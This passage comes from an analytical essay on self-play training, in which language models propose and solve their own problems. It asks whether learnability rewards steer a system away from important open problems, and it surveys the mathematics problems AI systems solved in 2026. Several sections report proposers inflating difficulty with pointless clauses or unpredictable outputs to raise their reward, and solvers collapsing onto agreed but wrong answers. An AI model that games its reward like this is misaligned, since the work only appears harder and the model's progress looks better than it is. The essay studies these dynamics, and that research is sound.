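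This counts against the simplest worry about learnability rewards, that a proposer will settle for easy problems. But solve rates and answer lengths don't show what made the later tasks hard. A program can be hard to trace because it uses an interesting algorithm or because it has many pointless steps. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* tries to distinguish these two kinds of difficulty for problems such as scheduling and supply planning. Its proposer gets a higher reward when a problem's constraints interact and a lower one when the problem contains duplicated parts, so making a problem bigger isn't enough to raise the reward. In the paper's experiments, this reward worked better than one based on the solve rate.

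Chae and colleagues also changed the difficulty that earns the highest reward, by replacing Absolute Zero's formula with R-Zero's, which peaks at a solve rate of one half. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that adjusting the reward alone isn't enough and that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of the system. The first conclusion fits the small effect, although they studied only one framework, with models of three and seven billion parameters. The second is less well supported, because the two systems differ in other ways and training R-Zero's proposer accounted for most of the gain on its smaller model.

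It's unclear from the same study how much the harder tasks help. With a few attempts per problem, the models trained through self-play did better than the originals. With many attempts, the originals caught up and moved slightly ahead, although that lead wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues take this to mean that self-play makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. The Lean results are somewhat more encouraging, since Bailey and colleagues' system also outperformed repeated sampling from the original model. The targets may have made the difference, or the original might have caught up with many more attempts.

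### Harder questions and worse labels in R-Zero

Rising difficulty also makes the labels less accurate in R-Zero, which has no verifier and uses the solver's own majority answers as labels. Huang and colleagues tested 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and found that label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third, so the questions had become harder for it. As the labels get worse, the solver also earns reward for repeating its own mistakes.

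Label accuracy was lower in a second check that used Gemini as the judge and a larger sample of questions. Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Separate models: mathematics score | Separate models: correct labels | One shared model: mathematics score | One shared model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
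| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

By the third round, about half the labels in the standard version were wrong, but the mathematics score was still rising. When one model both wrote and answered the questions, the labels were less accurate than the standard version's in every round, and the score fell after the first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident in its answers to questions it wrote itself.

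*AERO* (2026) found the same pattern in another system. Over five rounds of training, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35%. Labels from an alternative method remained much more accurate, but their accuracy also fell, which the paper attributes to the questions getting harder.

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main reason R-Zero eventually gets worse. Their smallest model (0.6B parameters) started to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half were. They suspect that training on self-written data reduces variety or amplifies a model's biases. However, comparing models of different sizes can't rule out bad labels, because larger models may tolerate more errors.

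*R-Diverse* (2026) offers some evidence that variety is lost. R-Zero's repetition penalty covers only the current batch, and repetition across rounds increases. A proposer can also satisfy the penalty by rewording familiar problems, because questions that look different can exercise the same skill.

### Controlling which tasks enter training

One response to such weaknesses in the reward is to keep bad tasks out of training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that this matters more for stability than the choice of reward. In their main experiment, a 4B model writes Python programs and learns to predict what they print. A gate admits a program to the training pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format gets in.

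They combined the gate with different rewards. The solver's reward depended either on the executor's output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agreed. The proposer's reward depended on the solver's failure rate, measured against either the executor's output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a miniature language of 15 operations, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

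| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | executor | executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | executor | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | proposer's claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | executor | executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | proposer's claim | executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
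| Off | executor | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | proposer's claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate on learned, and every run with it off collapsed. When the solver's reward depended on agreement, the solver collapsed by settling on the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. With the gate off, this happened faster when the proposer's reward used the executor's output. Pu and colleagues think such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers converge more easily.

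When the solver's reward used the executor's output, the Python runs collapsed for a different reason. The pool filled with programs whose output depends on incidental details, such as how Python orders a set or displays a decimal number. Nobody can reliably predict such an output, so the solver often fails, and the proposer is rewarded when it does. Pu and colleagues give that reward as 1 − p, with no stated exception for tasks the solver never gets right. An exception wouldn't have prevented the collapse, because the solver would sometimes guess a random output correctly.

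No reward works without the gate, except in the miniature language. There, a solver with a truthful reward stayed near its starting accuracy even without the gate, because the language can't produce ambiguous programs.

In the version with no truthful reward for either role, Pu and colleagues let 5% of the rejected programs through the gate. Accuracy on new problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but on the training tasks the gap between how often the solver's answers agreed and how often they were right widened from 0.16 to 0.44. With a 20% leak, accuracy on new problems was still 0.651, but with 40% it was 0.004. In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of the rejected programs through. By step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. It is odd that a 5% leak lowered accuracy so much more when it began later, and the results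 may vary a good deal between runs.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals passed the strict gate into the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems, and suggest bringing in tasks from outside.

### Difficulty without substance

The gate checks whether a task has a definite answer, not whether the task is any good. The long disjunctions in Lean were well-formed statements, and the solver had proved some of them, so such a gate would have let them through. Pu and colleagues describe their filter and the Guide as separate remedies that developers could combine. A filter can keep out tasks that are hard because they are broken, but valid tasks that are hard for no good reason have to be judged by another standard. In the Lean system, that standard came from the target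 theorems and a rubric that people had tuned.

Proposers in these experiments made their tasks harder rather than retreating to easy work, but they could easily do so with extra clauses, unpredictable outputs or questions whose answers the system got wrong. Rewarding only the solve rate can still help, since the Lean proposer trained this way beat an untrained one.

How far this carries over to research is uncertain, because none of these experiments involved research problems. The tasks were program outputs, competition-style questions and formal versions of existing exercises. The researchers judged them by whether they helped a solver on benchmarks or on theorems chosen in advance, so an interesting statement could still have counted as useless. All of these proposers also wrote their own problems, so they could pad them. A system that picks from a list of open problems can't add clauses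 to a conjecture to bring the solve rate into the right range. It can only choose a different conjecture, so a preference for problems within reach could have quite different effects.

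## Whether learnability favours tractable problems over important ones

When a system ranks a list of open problems by learnability, the order depends only on their predicted solve rates. Whether this ranks important problems lower depends on how importance relates to solve rate across the list.

### Neutrality and bias

Suppose first that important problems are equally common at every solve rate. A learnability rule that picks problems with solve rates near 0.26, where Absolute Zero's expected reward peaks for eight attempts, would then find important problems as often as a random draw would.

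A neutral rule can still be a poor one if important problems are rare. If one problem in a thousand matters a great deal, the rule will take about a thousand choices to find one. Important problems are probably at least this rare when a proposer writes its own, because it can generate endless statements about numbers or programs, and hardly anybody cares whether most of them are true.

Learnability can favour less important problems over more important ones only if the more important ones tend to have lower solve rates. The direction of the bias then depends on how hard the problems are, because the reward peaks at an intermediate solve rate and is low at both ends. At solve rates above the peak, the reward rises as problems get harder, so it would favour the more important ones. It would favour the less important ones only below the peak, where it falls as problems get harder. Open problems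 that people have tried and failed to solve probably lie mostly below the peak, so it is reasonable to worry about this bias in research if the correlation exists.

### What earlier researchers have left

The main reason to expect the correlation is that people have already solved most of the important problems that were easy. Peter Medawar, a medical researcher who won a Nobel prize, called research "the art of the soluble". "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991). If generations of scientists do this, they solve the important problems within reach and leave behind the important ones that looked hopeless and the unimportant ones that nobody bothered with. Medawar himself said that this way of choosing problems was why some of the most important problems in biology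 were not yet on the agenda of practical research.

A hypothetical example shows how this selection creates a correlation. There are 400 problems, 100 in each combination of easy or hard and important or unimportant. Scientists solve 90 of the easy important problems, 10 of the easy unimportant ones and none of the hard ones. Half of the easy problems were important at the start, but now only 10 of the remaining 100 are, compared with 100 of the 200 hard ones. None of the remaining problems has changed, but anyone who now chooses an easy one will usually get an unimportant one.

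The argument has gaps, because scientists may have left easy, important problems unsolved. They may not have recognised that a problem was important, or it may be hard for people but easy for a machine. New problems also keep arriving. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) gives the example of ancient DNA. Once researchers could sequence it in bulk, they raced to find out how much Neanderthals and Denisovans had contributed to the modern human gene pool. A problem like this can be both important and fairly easy for a while, because nobody had the means to attack it before.

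Some evidence also suggests that people search less thoroughly than the argument assumes. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) builds a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same article dealt with both. In 1983, the possible links that nobody had published outnumbered the known ones by 22 to 1. By 2008 the ratio was 188 to 1, yet the share of research that explored new links had hardly changed. Most of those unexplored pairs may be worthless, so the ratio doesn't show how many easy and important findings remain, but it makes assuming that people have found them all risky.

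The depletion argument is therefore most convincing for famous problems that many capable people have tried. It is weaker for new fields and for little-studied parts of old ones.

### Questions that no program can check

A question whose answer no program can check has no solve rate, so it gets no learnability reward, however important it is. As with depletion, this filter is biased only if the questions it excludes tend to be more important than the ones it keeps, which depends on what importance means. If the goal is a list of theorems, the filter does little harm, because a proof checker can check a formal proof of a famous conjecture as well as a proof of an exercise. It does more harm to questions that matter to people outside research. Bergstrom and colleagues mention the search for the cause of AIDS in the 1980s as a big problem. No program could have checked the candidate answers,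 because testing them took laboratory work and patient samples. Conceptual changes of the kind Weisskopf valued, such as physicists' new view of symmetry, are hard even to state as questions with a checkable answer.

Some answers are checkable but too expensive to check repeatedly. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but nobody would run eight trials to find out how learnable the question is. Physicists spent decades trying different ways to detect gravitational waves before the LIGO detectors succeeded. A developer could replace such a question with one that is cheaper to check, such as whether a simulated molecule binds to a simulated protein, but its answer may matter much less.

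Learnability can filter out important problems because they are too hard. The easier ones tend to be solved first, so those left are harder on average, but a better solver can solve more of them. Learnability can also filter out questions whose answers no program can check, and a better solver doesn't help with those.

### An invented example

Suppose a system can attempt four open problems, A to D, and we know each problem's chance of being solved in one attempt and how much its answer would matter. The solve rates and importance values in this table are invented. Here, p in R-Zero's formula is the true solve rate rather than the agreement among answers.

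| Problem | Solve rate p | Importance | Expected value of one attempt | Absolute Zero reward, 8 attempts | R-Zero formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.000007 | 0.000002 |

The expected value of an attempt, p times importance, is highest for C. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for B, which has less than a third of C's expected value. R-Zero's formula gives the highest reward to A, which has an eighth of C's. Choosing by importance alone would lead to D, which has the lowest expected value, a fortieth of C's.

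One success is enough in research, so suppose the system makes eight attempts at whichever problem it chooses. The expected values are then about 1.0 for A, 4.5 for B, 29.8 for C and 0.8 for D, so C is still far ahead.

These results depend on the invented numbers. If C's importance were below 62.5, B would be the best choice, and Absolute Zero's reward would also rank it first. But the reward ranks B first whatever C's importance is, because the formula doesn't include importance.

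Absolute Zero's expected reward depends on the number of attempts per problem. With 73 or more attempts, it is higher for C than for B, and with about four million it is highest for D. A developer could therefore get the system to choose C by adjusting the number of attempts, but would already have to know that C was the best choice.

If the solve rates stayed fixed and every attempt took the same effort, the best plan would be to work on C until it was solved, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then on B, A and finally D. D comes last, despite being by far the most important, because it would take a million attempts on average.

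### Tractability as part of a sensible choice

The simplest defence of learnability is that any sensible choice takes tractability into account, and problem D supports it. Medawar's advice also takes tractability into account, but as a limit. A scientist first rules out the problems that look unsolvable and then takes the most important one left. The scientist would choose C if "solvable" means that at least one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and B if it means at least one in ten. Learnability includes something like the first step but not the choice by importance, which Medawar also thought essential. In another passage, quoted by Farnam Street, he warned that dull or piffling problems yield "dull or piffling answers".

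Some scientists, like Hamming, make tractability part of the definition of importance. In Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), one contributor drew on Medawar to argue that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important. By that definition D is unimportant, so a researcher loses nothing by ignoring it. But B and C are both soluble, so the definition gives no reason to prefer B.

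In 1990, Loehle turned Medawar's idea into a graph of the payoff from solving a problem against its difficulty. The "Medawar zone" covers problems of intermediate difficulty. The graph looks like a learnability curve, but the two fall at the easy end for different reasons. In Loehle's graph, very easy problems have a low payoff because their answers are unlikely to be new or significant. Their learnability reward is low because the solver has nothing left to learn from them. Some easy problems have a high payoff despite Loehle's pattern. Suppose a fifth problem had an importance of 5 and the solver could solve it every time. One attempt would be worth 5, more than an attempt at C, but the learnability reward would be zero.

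So tractability justifies a low reward for hopeless problems. It doesn't justify a low reward for certain successes, or leaving importance out.

### How scientists make the trade-off

Human scientists also have to weigh the chance of success against the value of the answer, and Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans estimated part of that trade-off. They found that 85.8% of the links between chemicals in articles from 1983 to 2008 repeated links already in the literature. Another 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network of links.

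They then sorted articles by the most novel link in each and compared their citations, a rough measure of influence on later research. Articles with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical averaged 12.90.

These averages cover only published work, and a failed project gets no citations. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should therefore multiply each average by the chance of getting a publishable result. A new-link project can be expected to get at least as many citations as a conservative one if its chance of success is at least 8.38/11.00, or 0.76, times as high. For a new-chemical project, the figure is 0.65. If 80% of conservative projects succeeded, 61% of new-link projects and 52% of new-chemical projects would have to succeed to match them.

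Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans couldn't observe failed projects, but they think it unlikely that the risky ones succeed that often, so conservative work probably earns more citations on average. If they are right, and if only average citations mattered, preferring tractable problems would be sensible. The most adventurous articles had only about 54% more citations than the conservative ones, whereas in the invented example, C is 40 times as important as B.

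Averages can hide rare successes, though. Citations to the less common kinds of research also varied more. The most highly cited articles, and the work of scientists who had won any of 137 prizes, contained more new links and new chemicals than articles in general. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans conclude that some scientists gamble on extraordinary impact. If a few exceptional results account for much of the importance of research, a rule that favours reliable success will miss much of that importance.

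The same data show that human selection also has flaws. James Evans, one of the three, said in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) that young researchers under pressure to frequently publish will favour incremental experiments. A learnability reward creates a different incentive, because it gives nothing for solving a problem that was certain to be solved. It could conceivably lead to more ambitious choices than a scientist worried about the next job would make, although this comparison doesn't test that.

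The model by Bergstrom and colleagues shows how a large prize can make up for difficulty. In the model, scientists decide whether to leave their usual work and join a race to solve a big problem. Each has some amount of scientific capital, which covers ability, money, staff and contacts. A scientist's expected gain from joining is

(own capital / total capital in the race) × (prize − difficulty × cost of time) − entry cost.

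In one example, the prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the cost of time 1 and the entry cost 4. The prize minus the difficulty times the cost of time is 15. Alice has a capital of 10 and Bob has 5, so Bob can expect a third of that 15, or 5, which leaves him a gain of 1 after the entry cost. Carol, who has a capital of 4, would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. If the difficulty doubled to 10, Bob would lose 0.67 and drop out too. Raising the prize to 25 would bring him back, since the extra 5 covers the extra cost of the harder problem.

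A learnability reward does not include a prize for solving a problem, so greater importance cannot make up for a low solve rate. Adding a prize would help only if it reflected the problem's importance. Bergstrom and colleagues point out that scientists may gain prestige from problems of little value to society, and that academia may undervalue important ones.

### A moving frontier

So far the solve rates have been fixed, but training changes them. Once the solver has mastered A and B, the reward for them falls to zero and harder problems take their place. A proposer that begins with trivial exercises could therefore eventually reach important problems. Hamming thought something similar happens with people. He quoted a department head at Bell Labs who compared knowledge and productivity to compound interest, and he added that the more you know, the more you learn.

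This is a good reply to the claim that learnability keeps a system on easy work forever, but how much it helps with important problems depends on how far the frontier moves. If each round of training doubled every solve rate, C would pass 0.25 after 4 rounds and D after 18. But Huang and colleagues saw R-Zero's scores peak within three rounds. The much longer Lean run suggests that this early decline isn't a limit on self-play in general.

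Doubling every solve rate in each round assumes that practice on learnable problems also improves the solver at the important one. If the practice has nothing to do with D, the solver could improve for 18 rounds while D's solve rate stayed at one in a million. Even if C and D come within reach, thousands of other problems may do so in the same round, and the system would have no reason, based on solve rates alone, to attempt C or D first.

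### Stepping stones and direction

Working on easy problems can also help researchers solve a particular hard one. Hamming thought that famous scientists often fail because they stop planting "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow" and try to get the big result straight away. He thought Claude Shannon, his former office-mate, made this mistake after founding information theory.

The invented example shows why this can justify choosing B. Suppose solving B would double C's solve rate to 0.04. B takes 4 attempts on average and C would then take 25, so the system could expect to solve both in 29 attempts, compared with 50 for C alone if it began with C. Working on B first is now the best plan, and Absolute Zero's reward leads to it. But the reward for B is 0.65 whether or not B helps with C, so learnability leads to the right choice here by luck.

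A longer path requires a lucky choice at every step. Suppose an important problem is five steps away, and at each step the system can choose among ten equally learnable problems, only one of which leads towards it. A system that follows one path and chooses by solve rate alone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking the right path. Exploring every path would mean solving more than 100,000 problems.

A solver is much more likely to reach an important problem if problems share skills. If practice on the ten problems at one level prepares the solver for all ten at the next, it can cover five levels with 50 problems and doesn't have to choose among paths. Whether a series of learnable problems leads to an important one without any signal of direction therefore depends largely on how widely skills transfer.

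The evidence so far is mixed. Zhao and colleagues got large gains in mathematics from practice on code, so some skills transfer widely. In the Lean experiment, self-play helped with the chosen theorems only when the proposer saw them, although a proposer that didn't see them might have done better with a different instruction. These results suggest that undirected practice can improve general ability, but that solving particular hard problems takes some direction.

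Knowing which problems they hope to solve eventually can help people choose what to work on now. Hamming estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind. A scientist with such a list can check whether each small result helps with any of those problems. Solve rates alone don't give a system the information it would need to do this.

Even when researchers know the steps to a solution, they may not finish if each step earns its own reward. In another example from Bergstrom and colleagues, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to find out how a bacterium of songbirds has begun to infect ducks and geese. They must first find the mutations responsible and then work out how those mutations act. The prize is 60 for the first stage and 30 for the second, which also has a higher entry cost. If they can publish the first stage separately, both work on it, but Elton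 then leaves because his expected gain from the second stage doesn't cover its entry cost. If only the complete solution earns credit, both stay to the end.

From the example's figures, the expected time to a complete solution is 2.44 units if the researchers publish in stages and 2.31 if they don't, even though each must then solve both stages alone. Bergstrom and colleagues also report that society is better off without publication in stages, by 55.28 to 51.03. Discounting all the costs at the example's stated rate reverses that ranking, so the finding that publishing in stages delays the solution is firmer than the finding about social benefit.

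The model doesn't apply directly, because a proposer has no rivals or entry costs. But a learnability reward also treats each step separately. If the solver always fails at a step, the proposer gets no reward for proposing it, even if it is the only step left before an important result.

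## Which open problems AI systems have solved

If people have already solved most of the easy important problems, AI systems should succeed mainly on open problems that few people had tried. By late 2026, AI systems had solved enough open problems in mathematics to partly check this prediction. The check is only partial because the list of solved problems depends both on what the systems can solve and on which problems they tried, whether people or the systems chose them. Developers also tend to announce successes without the failures, which gives what Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call "a numerator without a denominator".

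### The first Erdős problems to fall

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some became central to whole fields, while others attracted almost no attention. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists 1,217 of them. In September 2026, 652 were still unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

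For some of these problems, the label "open" was weak evidence of difficulty. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed.

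AI systems later produced new solutions, and Bloom's assessment of them mostly fits the prediction. He writes that many of the problems were obscure and had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But he names three that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

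Many Erdős problems are obscure, so obscure successes don't by themselves show a bias. Bloom later picked about a tenth of the unsolved problems as the most interesting and difficult, and he estimated that AI had solved three to five of that calibre by August 2026. If AI had solved 30 to 50 Erdős problems in all by then, about a tenth of its successes were of that calibre too, which would suggest no bias against them. If the total was much higher, AI had solved disproportionately many of the lesser problems.

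The result also depended on which problems people chose to try. Anyone could give an Erdős problem to a chatbot, and nobody knows how many people did or which problems they picked. Tsoukalas and colleagues avoided this by running a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to an open-source library had translated into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%, from seven problems, of which they count four as unambiguously settled. This run gives a success rate for the translated statements but doesn't compare important problems with minor ones.

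### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He chose only those whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. This criterion is closest to importance as influence on later research, although Bloom calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement".

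Epoch tested five models on 68 conjectures: a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic. To solve a conjecture, a model had to write a Lean proof of it or of its negation, which a separate program then checked. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two and the other models solved none, so 2 of the 340 attempts succeeded.

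Every model tried every conjecture, and Epoch reported the failures, so the low scores reflect what the models could solve under these conditions rather than a preference for easy problems. AI systems have done much better on research questions known to have short answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier test in which four AI systems attempted ten questions that mathematicians had answered but not published. Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing grade. That test accepted proofs in ordinary language, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

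Epoch then gave Astra more attempts at the 68 conjectures, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five. The last column of the table shows the reward for these results under Absolute Zero's formula, which is 1 − p for mixed results and 0 otherwise.

| Problem | Subject | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Learnability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
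| 74 | Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 0 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 0 |
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 0.50 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 | 0.67 |
| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | 0.67 |
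| 56 others | Various | 0 of 172 | – | 0 |

A learnability rule would rank problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, level with the 63 conjectures it never solved, because the reward is zero in both cases. Yet the two problems were among the cheapest to solve, and Bloom had chosen them because they were interesting. They were well worth asking about even though they are useless for training. The success rates are rough because the attempts varied in budget and set-up.

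The failures are also weak evidence that a conjecture was beyond Astra's reach. Even the 56 unsolved conjectures in the table, which Astra tried more than once, got only about three attempts each. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

Others soon solved more of the list. Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month. This count includes solutions found without AI. Still, a quarter of a list chosen for interest and difficulty was solved within about two months, so important open problems don't necessarily stay out of reach for long. Testing whether they take longer to solve than minor ones would require running the same systems on both kinds with the same budget.

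The need for a Lean proof probably affects which important problems are solved first. The proof that settled the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. With a budget of $300, a model has a much better chance if the proof is short and uses elementary methods. Bloom describes the arguments for problems 74 and 126 as elementary. He calls the proof for problem 548 "surprisingly short and elegant", although the conjecture had been open since 1962. Short proofs can therefore settle important problems, so the Lean requirement doesn't have to favour unimportant ones.

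### A collection graded by significance

Epoch has another collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which does grade problems by significance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers:

- moderately interesting: at least two teams have worked on the problem, but it isn't a priority for any large research programme;
- solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy with this as a typical piece of work;
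- major advance: the median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note;
- breakthrough: the median mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

The unsigned blog post *Moderately Interesting* (extrasmall0) reports that the first 15 problems consisted of four moderately interesting ones, five solid results, three major advances and three breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem from the lowest tier, moderately interesting, after two people prompted it to try. This fits the prediction, but a problem picked at random from the 15 would have a 27% chance of being in that tier.

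In July 2026, Epoch AI removed this problem, about networks called hypergraphs, because in hindsight it wasn't notable enough, according to the change log in *FrontierMath*. In March, Epoch had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. AI may have solved the problems that the experts had overrated, or the experts may have thought less of the problems after seeing them solved. Either way, a count of solutions by tier depends on when the experts graded the problems.

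Epoch expanded the collection to 50 problems in July, and people and AI systems have since solved several more. The change log doesn't give the tiers of those problems, so it doesn't show whether the lower tiers are being solved first. It is also unclear how much credit the AI systems deserve. Epoch provisionally marked one problem, about a grid of numbers called a Hadamard matrix, as solved by AI, but the reported solution credits three people as well as Claude. A coauthor of the solution to another problem said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions that people actively directed but would probably not have found without AI. In such cases, people helped choose the approach, even when an AI system supplied the decisive step.

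Epoch acknowledges that the collection has a built-in bias. Each problem needs a program that can check a solution, so most require finding a concrete object or an algorithm, and very many important questions don't qualify. Epoch adds that AI may be especially well suited to such problems. If so, the results could overstate how well AI does on important mathematics generally.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

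On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026), employees then picked the results that seemed especially significant to them.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give the model's solve rate, because employees may have left out correct answers they thought minor, and some of the published results are only partial solutions. The employees' selection also makes the release a poor test of the predicted pattern, because even if the model had mostly solved minor problems, the published set would contain mainly the ones that looked important.

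It isn't known how OpenAI compiled the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of them itself, because they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release contains some evidence of what an AI system chooses to work on, but nobody outside the company can separate those problems from the ones that people chose.

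OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. He also wanted the company to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. In August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

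A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Experts disagree more about how significant the results are. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If these results hold up, they would be more than incremental. Michael Douglas, a mathematician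 at Harvard, said the release began a new era for mathematics.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialism in number theory and found only seven notable, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI's employees had already filtered the manuscripts for significance, which suggests that their standard was much lower than his, though this is one person's opinion of one field. Other experts have had trouble judging the papers at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

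People may also have put extra effort into the most famous problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed a fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro on average. The exceptions included a result related to the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. If those two used more computing or human help, they are examples of what AI systems can produce when people consider a problem important enough to justify extra effort.

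An important answer can also come from fairly ordinary methods. In September, Scientific American described a result by Astra whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A solver that mostly recombines known ideas may therefore settle important questions, especially where nobody has tried the right combination.

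### Research without an automatic check

Most research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers and had each paper's authors judge the results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. People had chosen the questions, so the agents failed at carrying out the research, not at choosing what to study. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering without producing an answer that experts accept.

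In a much larger study of human scientists' use of AI, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics overall, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

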